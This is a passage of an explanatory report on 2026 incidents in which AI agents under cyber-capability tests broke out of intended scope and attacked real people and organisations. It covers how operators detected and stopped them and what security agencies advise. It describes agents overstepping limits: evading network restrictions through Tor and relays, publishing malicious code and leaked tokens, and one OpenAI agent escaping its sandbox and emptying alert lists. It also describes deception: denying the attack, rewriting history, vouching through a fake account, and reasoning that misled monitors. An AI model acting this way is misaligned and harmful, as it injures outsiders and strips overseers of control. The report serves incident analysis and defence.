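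No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, which already allowed internet access. The software developer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network, and thought attacks on real targets were to be expected when the classifiers were off too. AISI allowed the access because human attackers have it, so a test without it could underestimate what a model can do. That is a good reason to let agents download tools, but a poor reason to let them write to strangers. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

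### From the alert to the stop

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had proposed to the open-source project.

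AISI then treated the matter as a security incident. It halted every evaluation connected with the test and blocked its staff from using the strongest models. Within an hour of the alert, it terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines. It left the full review of the 122 runs for the following hours and days.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced an alert about network scanning to their evaluation and let the evaluation continue. AISI's staff had an easier decision, because network scanning is normal in a hacking test, whereas a malicious change to a stranger's software is plainly out of bounds.

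Isolating the machines would have cut off any background programs that survived the end of a run. Blocking the models kept colleagues from starting them in another test. AISI reached the models through an API, so it could block its own staff's access without affecting the developers' other customers. It also had no copies of the models to track down, which took OpenAI about ten days.

AISI was right to stop all the related evaluations, because agents in separate runs were helping each other. One Mythos 5 agent, in a different run from the 34-hour attack, deliberately published a GitHub access token. Agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, found and used it. If AISI had ended only the run that set off the alert, any of these agents still active could have carried on.

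AISI's public account does not give the time of the alert or name the person who ordered the stop. Other operators would benefit from knowing whether the evaluation team could end the runs itself or needed permission from security staff or a manager. The response may have been quick partly because 28 July was a Tuesday and people were at work, and an alert early on a Sunday morning would be a harder test.

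### Three days without an alert

The agents' out-of-scope actions began on Saturday 25 July. AISI gives only the date, so detecting them could have taken anywhere from two and a quarter to three and a half days. Stopping them took at most an hour, or just over 1% of the total time if detection took three days.

A faster stop would therefore have helped very little. Halving the time from alert to stop would have ended the run 30 minutes sooner, but an alert half an hour after the first action would have ended it almost three days sooner. At six tool calls a minute, an agent makes about 26,000 calls in three days.

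Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly." It is fair to say that AISI stopped it quickly, but "caught it" gives the institute too much credit.

AISI was also lucky that the agent used Tor, which stands out in network logs. An ordinary connection to GitHub looks much like a tool download, which AISI allowed. According to The Hacker News, the agent failed to register accounts over Tor and then succeeded through another kind of relay. If it had tried that relay first, AISI's monitoring might have found nothing unusual. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent and four Mythos 5 agents used public tunnelling services to make attack tools on their test machines reachable from the internet. The first alert still came from the Tor traffic.

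While the agent was still at work, a member of the public opened a suspicious script in an isolated container, spotted the malicious code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied everything, rewrote the history of its changes and used a second account to vouch for the code. The person presumably had no way to alert AISI, because the agent's invented identities did not connect it to a government test.

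AISI says its general security monitoring detected the traffic after it occurred, and that a monitor watching the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Inspect's time and token limits could not serve as such a monitor.

The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. The Hacker News reports that a plan to restrict agents to approved internet domains had been pending since April because AISI prioritized building harder ranges.

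On 21 July, a week before the alert, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Two days later, it described how its staff were testing the internal monitors of AI companies. The institute therefore had staff who knew a good deal about monitoring agents, but it ran its own test without such a monitor.

### Would clearer instructions have prevented the attack?

Out-Law, a law firm's news service, notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. It had assumed that models with alignment training (training meant to make them act as their developers intend) would not need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so near-impossible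 tasks may explain some of the rule-breaking but not all of it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested how much difference better information would have made. They took the record of the 34-hour attack up to the moment before the agent submitted its malicious code. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, while another program generated fake results for its tool calls so that nothing reached the internet.

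The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition therefore helped a great deal but was not reliable. It might work better in the operator's original instructions, where a rule about scope would normally appear, than in a summary. Operators should still include one because it takes almost no effort, but they also need a barrier that works when the agent ignores the prohibition.

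Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, though this may be partly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing it. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

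A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent knows it is doing harm could miss many attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the agents did consider harm, they often decided that the target was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files.

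A monitor that accepted this reasoning would let the attack proceed. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident. A monitor is safer if it checks facts that don't depend on the agent's assessment, such as whether the address the agent is about to contact belongs to the range.

### What remained on public services

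Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had put on other organisations' systems. One agent had put a malicious installer in 145 GitHub repositories. The code ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updating service, though AISI found no sign that it escaped them. The agent that published the access token had also left a note explaining how other agents should share the account.

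AISI could end a run by itself, but it needed other people's help with most of what the agents had left behind.

| Left behind | Who could deal with it |
|---|---|
| Fake GitHub accounts and the published token | GitHub, by suspending the accounts |
| Malicious code proposed to the open-source project | The maintainer, who rejected it |
| 145 repositories with a malicious installer | GitHub |
| Hidden instructions to AI coding tools, in a public bug report | The maintainer or GitHub |
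| Accounts with six providers of network services | Each provider |
| Messages and files sent to the maintainers | The recipients, once someone had warned them |

GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and it suspended the account the agents had shared. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also approached other affected parties.

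AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour. That is true of the agents and the machines they ran on, but the material on GitHub had to be cleaned up separately. AISI notified GitHub before it published its account on 4 August, a week after the runs stopped, but has not said when. The delay matters because a published token or a malicious installer can do harm for as long as it stays online. The published account also names no repositories, so outsiders cannot check that all 145 are gone.

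Complete transcripts make this kind of clean-up much easier. The operator can search them for every account the agents opened and every message they sent, then give each company a list. If an emergency stop destroyed the logs, the operator would have to rely on outsiders to report what they found.

### The changes since July

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. It would no longer allow internet access by default, and staff would have to justify it for each test. It would add live monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions. It would design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and set limits in advance on how far the model could go. AISI also said it would check that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

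UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute called this the first phase of the work and was resuming most of its evaluations about two months after the incident. Anthropic says that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

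Restricting the network is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it works even if nobody notices the agent's behaviour. But a list of approved sites is not enough if it includes GitHub. Agents have good reasons to download tools from GitHub, but it also let them open accounts and propose malicious code. The rules would have to allow downloads while blocking uploads and registrations. AISI could instead copy the necessary tools to a server inside the test network, but that server would need to have no route to the internet, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server that had one.

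For live monitoring, AISI planned to have a second model review each action before the harness carries it out. This cuts detection time to almost zero but slows the test. If an agent makes a tool call every ten seconds and each review adds five seconds, a 34-hour run would take 51 hours.

False alarms would be a bigger problem. AISI concedes that permitted and forbidden actions both look like attacks in a hacking test. At six calls a minute, a 34-hour run contains about 12,240 calls, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would interrupt the run about 122 times. If staff had to review each interruption, they would soon be tempted to approve them without looking. Network rules would reduce this burden, since the monitor would no longer have to classify connections that the rules block.

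Moving tests off the real internet can also make their results less reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July attack because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently elsewhere. Even so, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats containment as essential, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This priority seems right, because researchers can work on making simulations more convincing without putting strangers at risk.

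### The search of past tests and METR's review

AISI estimates that agents acted against outsiders for three days without an alert, but this covers only the incident it detected. Agents might have done the same in earlier tests without anyone noticing. By early August, AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing almost four million messages, for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. It had not published a separate report on the results by mid-November.

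AISI also asked METR to review the incident independently. In August they were still settling the scope. Järviniemi and colleagues later wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts and the necessary access with METR. AISI's early analysis of the agents' motives relied on summaries of their reasoning. Its researchers have since worked from the full reasoning, which METR will also need in order to check their conclusions.

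METR could also establish when each alert and command occurred and who had the authority to stop the runs, if its review covers the response as well as the models' behaviour. UK AISI had not listed a METR review among its publications by mid-November.

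## Irregular: test environments run by an outside company for three AI developers

AISI's staff could end their own runs and isolate their own machines, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta outsource some of their hacking tests to Irregular, a security company that builds simulated networks for their models to attack. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and raised $80 million in September 2025, at a reported valuation of $450 million.

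Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. In many of them, the model has to find a flag hidden on another machine. Some tests include internet access, as AISI's did. In the tests described here, the machines were connected to the internet, and models from all three developers broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had believed that the machines were cut off, and their models were told so in the prompts.

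### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which Claude, the company's model, could have reached the internet. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents in six runs, the earliest from April.

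That count was too low because the search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. Irregular had built all four evaluations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

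| Model | Runs | What it did to outsiders | How the run or attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | 1 | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's data | The token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
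| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model stopped the attack itself |

Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. No person or monitor intervened in any of the endings that Anthropic describes. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its time ran out.

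### Whether the models stopped by themselves

Only the internal research model stopped after noticing that its target was real. It recognised a company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three it had examined.

Later experiments suggested that the model had stopped by chance, so an operator could not rely on it to do so again. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays.

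Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on, generally assuming that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet and reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if so, but then convinced itself that it was not.

The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task before it had attacked anyone outside the test, because it had accidentally made its target unreachable. The command for abandoning the task failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and each attempt failed. In the meantime, it looked for other ways to finish and broke into a third party's machine. If the first failed command had triggered an alert, staff would have known that the run had no further purpose.

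Giving a model a working way to quit a broken task can make a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it had a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay started after the model had begun debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

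The research model's target had disappeared because the environment automatically shut it down after 24 hours. The time limit didn't apply to the agent, which went looking for a replacement. Ending the run whenever the assigned target stops responding would probably have prevented both this incident and the one in January. This halt condition doesn't require anyone to judge whether the agent is behaving badly.

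Shorter runs would have helped with Opus 4.7. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions on the fictional target before it found the real company. But testers often want to know what a model can do in a long run, and a limit that seems obvious in hindsight would have cut off many harmless runs.

### OpenAI's and Meta's incidents

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations it then knew of on Monday 27 July. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July, according to OpenAI's account, published on 4 August (OpenAI, 2026).

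OpenAI's model, which the company doesn't name, was also supposed to attack a fictional target whose name matched a real website. It broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

Meta confirmed its incident in the same week. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, was meant to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website had the same name. The Information reported that the model had also altered that company's internal systems. When ComplexDiscovery's article was published, Meta had not confirmed this or released a full account of the incident. It is not publicly known when Meta learned of the incident or who told it.

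Models from the different developers seem to have attacked the same website. Irregular describes one real domain that several models mistook for part of the challenge, and Opus 4.7 found user accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents left. Each developer saw only its own transcripts, so only Irregular could have noticed the pattern.

Anthropic halted its own tests on 23 July but did not tell Irregular until 27 July, and OpenAI heard on 29 July. Anthropic's halt could not protect anyone from another developer's model in the same environment. Irregular had fixed the fault by 30 July, but there is no public record of whether it was still running tests for other customers between 23 and 27 July. Anyone who stops a test because of a fault in a shared environment should tell the environment's owner at once, even before knowing exactly what happened.

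### Who could have stopped the runs

Anthropic and Irregular each controlled parts of the test, so either could presumably have stopped a run without the other. The table shows how they divided control, as far as the companies have described it.

| Part of the test | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's and Meta's tests | Stop available to its controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | OpenAI and Meta | Refuse the model's use |
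| Harness | Anthropic, at least in the January incident | Not public; presumably Irregular | End the run |
| Environment and network | Irregular | Irregular | Close the internet connection or shut down the machines |
| Monitoring | Both companies had records; neither caught the fault live | Not public | Raise the alert |
| Final say over stopping | Not public | Not public | Order the others to act |

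ComplexDiscovery points out that the contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell who had to check the network or how the companies divided liability. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Perhaps each company thought the other had checked that the network was isolated.

None of these stop controls helped while nobody was watching. Anthropic's staff halted all cyber evaluations within a day of looking at the transcripts, but by then the attacks had been over for weeks or months. Nobody discovered the January incident until August.

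Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. The six runs were among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so sampling was unlikely to work well. A random 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance of including any of them.

Like AISI, Irregular finds permitted and forbidden attacks hard to tell apart in a test's logs. Anthropic's experience supports this. The filters on its public models flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts it tested, including many turns before the models reached the internet. The harmful actions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations and usually came hundreds of turns into a run.

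But in an environment meant to have no internet access, any connection to a public address is a fault, and a network rule could detect it and end the run without interpreting the agent's conduct. Before the test starts, a script could also try to reach an outside website from every machine.

The script would have to include the target machines. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent's own container had a direct connection. But the research model got out through the machines it was supposed to attack, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the task. A check of only the agent's sandbox could have missed the last two routes.

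If someone had been watching, ending the run would have been much safer than sending the agent a warning. In replays of Mythos 5's run, a reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

### The pause and the conditions for resuming

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company has resumed its internal and partner-run cyber evaluations. It had paused the internal ones only briefly. They now run with a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

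Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and kept some closed until staff could review them by hand. The company modified the classifier for use in training so that models would not learn to evade it.

Outside partners that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. By default, they use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and they keep the model's access keys out of the agent's reach. Partners must verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable.

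The prompt must define the scope of the test and state its limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to conclude that the real internet is a simulation.

Partners must also run a live monitor that is given the scope of the test and, if the agent goes outside it, alerts a person and ends the exercise. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first decide whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave the agreed scope, so access depends on having a working stop. The published practices do not specify which company's staff should receive the alert or who may approve a restart.

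Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Like OpenAI's replay, this test used cases the company already knew about. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning misled it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

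OpenAI promised in August to review its outside testing, including how it and its partners agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions. In its statement, OpenAI set no new rule on when a partner must end a run. No changes at Meta are publicly known.

Irregular disabled the affected scenario and searched its logs. It also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In the same article, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls keeping models offline during tests a matter of "basic control measures".

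### Misconfiguration or escape

Irregular's spokesperson stressed that the incidents involved neither a sandbox escape nor "a sophisticated cyber action", according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The claim about sandbox escape is fair, because the models in Irregular's tests used connections that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their sandbox. The claim about sophistication is harder to accept for Mythos 5, which took well over a thousand actions to get the accounts it needed to publish its package.

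Misconfiguration does not fully explain the incidents. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew that judgment in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its tool calls one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the actual run, the model clearly interpreted only about 1% as coming from real systems. Closing the connection would have prevented these incidents, but a model that explains away evidence that it is acting on real systems could do so again on another platform.

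Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says that its customers' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. But Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario and different victims for each of its first three incidents. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language to make several compromises sound like one. Irregular has given no total, and in August it declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected.

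Irregular's published guidance consists mainly of the lessons in its statement of 14 August. The company recommends that testers and customers document each test's setup together, recheck fictional names before every run because new websites keep appearing, and agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. It also promised a fuller white paper on containment, which appears not to have come out by late November.

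### Outside checks before a test

An independent auditor could have found the open connection before the tests began. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and three other companies pledged in September to work with an outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. Such an audit could cover contractors' test environments, though NPR's description of the pledge does not mention them.

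The auditor could try to reach the internet from each machine and compare the fictional names with registered domains. It could also start a harmless agent, order a stop and see what keeps running. An auditor that told such an agent to abandon its task might have found the broken exit command that trapped Opus 4.6.

The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that contracts cover the test infrastructure as well as the test, and that every evaluation leave a record of its configuration. The tester could then tell a customer months later which runs had used a faulty setup. Such records could have helped Anthropic in July, when its search missed a whole set of connected machines.

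The best objection to checking environments in advance is that they change too quickly. Irregular has two or three days for a typical job and varies parameters between simulations, so an auditor's approval on Monday may not apply to the machines running on Thursday. Krywko raises the same problem for AI audits in general in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A sensible answer is to have the auditor approve an automatic check that runs before every test, then inspect its records from time to time. Someone would still have to make sure that a failed check prevents the test from starting.

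Outside auditors may also lack independence or make mistakes, and Irregular was itself an outside specialist. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator with access similar to an employee's, and will pay for the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued against such ties. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of an access key in March, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

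METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks. It may interview Anthropic's employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention access to Irregular's staff or systems. METR would probably need that access to find out why the connection was open.

Someone needs to monitor even a well-checked environment during a test. In October, the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist. Neely (2026) recounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but they recognised the copy and returned to the live site twice. Oversight had lapsed while a manager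 was on medical leave. Epoch has since proposed that testers obtain consent beforehand, monitor actively during a test and report fully afterwards.

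## Guidance from security agencies and standards bodies on stopping agents

The rules that OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic adopted after July apply only to their own tests and partners. Government agencies have published advice for everyone else, some of it in response to the same incidents. All of this advice is voluntary, and most is written for organisations that use agents in their ordinary work. Only one document, from three US agencies, is mainly about training and testing models.

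### The UK's advice to "pull the plug"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on agents in a blog post on 20 August 2026. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, the advice is for people who design and run environments for agents, in public bodies and in companies of every size. That audience would include the operators of evaluation platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the post.

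The NCSC wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately when someone detects or reports an incident. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that this may take more than ending the agent's process, and that operators should also be able to quickly cut its network access and its connection to the model. In the invented example of 200 runs, these steps would not cancel the queue or revoke the copied key, so an operator should add those two actions to the NCSC's list.

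The NCSC also recommends keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model separate where possible, so that operators can cut the connection between them. If the agent and the model share a machine, the operator may have to shut down the whole machine and lose evidence. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, the agent has no outside connection and the organisation hosts the model itself. The organisation can then switch the model off without affecting anyone else's customers.

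The NCSC suggests running experiments during office hours at first, and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on a Saturday, three days before anyone noticed. The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to trace an agent's activity to its operator, for example through internet addresses they can look up. This might have helped the member of the public who spotted the malicious code in July contact AISI. But that agent used Tor and other relays to hide its address, so the operator would also have to force all traffic through a known gateway.

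Instructions to the agent should state when it must stop and ask a person. The NCSC warns that an agent may lose such instructions when it compresses its history during a long task, and advises operators not to rely on prompts alone. AISI's replays support this advice, since Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even after reading an instruction not to.

For higher-risk work, the NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for the agents and wants the agents monitored in real time. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already said in response to the July incidents that detection after the fact would not be enough.

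### The joint guidance of May 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A hacking test with the safeguards off does not fit that description, but many of the guidance's controls would still be useful on a test platform.

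Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and a registry entry. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. OpenAI's ten-day effort to shut down every copy of its models suggests that this comparison would help when stopping agents.

The guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also recommends checking permission centrally for every request, so that a block takes effect without waiting for a token to expire. However, an outage of the central service could halt every agent. That is usually acceptable in a test, but the operator's stop command should not depend on the same service.

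The guidance recommends that developers build in ways for people to interrupt an agent during a task, and rules that automatically reduce its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. The guidance also recommends "graceful degradation", meaning that a system keeps partly working when some of its functions fail. This makes sense for an agent that helps run a power grid, but a hacking test should stop if its monitor fails.

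The guidance recommends that authorised commands carry a cryptographic signature, which is the closest any of the documents comes to explaining how to authenticate a stop. A signature check would have defeated the impersonator in Perez's example. However, a signature proves only that the sender had the right key, and the guidance does not specify who should hold a key for stopping agents.

The guidance also doesn't ask organisations to name a person who can stop an agent. But the NCSC's own blog post about the guidance, reprinted by New Business, says that before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and "ultimately who can stop it". The NCSC wants these people to have both the power and the incentive to intervene. An engineer who expects to be blamed for wasting a night's computing on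 a false alarm may hesitate to stop an agent, even with the authority to do so.

### US practices for training and testing

The document most relevant to the July incidents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026. NIST is the US standards institute, and CISA is the agency responsible for protecting civilian networks and infrastructure. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

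The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions, without instructions to do so, that compromise the operator's limits or controls. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. In either case, operators should be able to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly. They should also write down in advance how to score an incident's severity and respond to particular scenarios, and use software to enforce those responses.

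What OpenAI's responders found on 27 June would probably have met this definition. A written policy might have required the on-call staff to end the run, or at least to explain why they were letting it continue.

The definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, which the agencies count as instructed. This distinction may be useful for classifying incidents later, but it should not affect the decision to stop an agent. An operator who sees an agent attacking a stranger's server can't know immediately whether instructions on a web page caused the attack.

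According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also have shutdown policies for failed controls and for monitors that stop working or are tampered with. Such policies would apply to tool calls that Hawk's monitor can't assess and to the alert lists that an OpenAI agent emptied. Operators would have to check the whole route from monitor to person to notice that alerts no longer reach anyone, perhaps with a regular test alert that someone must acknowledge.

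Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk. A full check before OpenAI's restart on 7 July might have exposed the package server's other weaknesses, or at least the lack of live monitoring.

The joint guidance told designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of agents five months before the October practices did, and two of the same agencies helped write both. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* nevertheless calls the October practices the first government effort to do this. They are new mainly in their attention to training and testing.

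In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the practices for recommending monitoring of the model, harness, machine and network, but not of identities and access tokens. The objection is fair, since a copied token can still work after the run ends. The co-founder also complains that the document does not address the outsiders whom agents attack. It does ask operators to accept reports from outsiders and coordinate with those affected, but it is not written for a victim who needs somebody else's test stopped.

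### NIST's work on identity and incident response

MANAGE 2.4, a short item in NIST's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, recommends that organisations have ways to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. It does not specify a time limit or a login method. It is also hard to apply to a hacking test, where attacking computers is the intended use, unless the operator has defined which computers the agent may attack.

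*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles for agents' identities. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, which staff can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be logged in a record it can't alter. The principles cover business and consumer agents in general.

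The most valuable of these for a test platform is the link between an agent and the person who launched it. OpenAI's responders could have acted sooner on 19 July if they had been able to trace each flagged account to a run and its owner. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide. The commercial products that block agents' identities already implement parts of this guidance.

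NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. Participants doubted that isolating one machine would always contain an agent with access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The Modal container that OpenAI's agents used two months after the meeting confirmed this doubt. Participants wanted better ways to revoke credentials and to contain an agent based on what it has permission to reach. They also warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That warning supports halting agents automatically for the clearest violations.

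### Singapore's advisory on the Hugging Face attack

IMDA's *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository* is an advisory from Singapore's regulator for the communications and media industries. It makes four recommendations to organisations that run agents and evaluations:

- Treat test agents as untrusted, with strict sandboxes, isolated networks and defined targets.
- Harden any system that the agents can reach from the sandbox, such as a package server.
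- Keep an AI model on the organisation's own machines for investigating incidents.
- Log every tool call, command and web request in durable storage.

None of these is a way to stop an agent. IMDA comes closer in its advice to organisations that host or use models, as Hugging Face does. It advises them to set up alerts that block unusual autonomous activity, such as thousands of short actions, and notify responders. The guidance therefore recommends an automatic block for the victim's side, but its advice to the organisation running the test is about containing agents and reconstructing what they did.

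The timing may explain the omission. IMDA wrote the advisory while OpenAI was still planning its technical report. It was not yet public that OpenAI had failed to act on warnings, so the incident looked like a failure of isolation. An updated advisory could add a sentence recommending a stop control.

The recommendation to keep a separate model comes from Hugging Face's experience. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked real attack commands, so Hugging Face used a model on its own machines. A separate model would also help an operator who has to block the strongest models during a stop, as AISI did, but still needs to search thousands of transcripts for what the agents left behind. It should run on unaffected machines and have no tools that could restart the test.

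### Testing a stop with a drill

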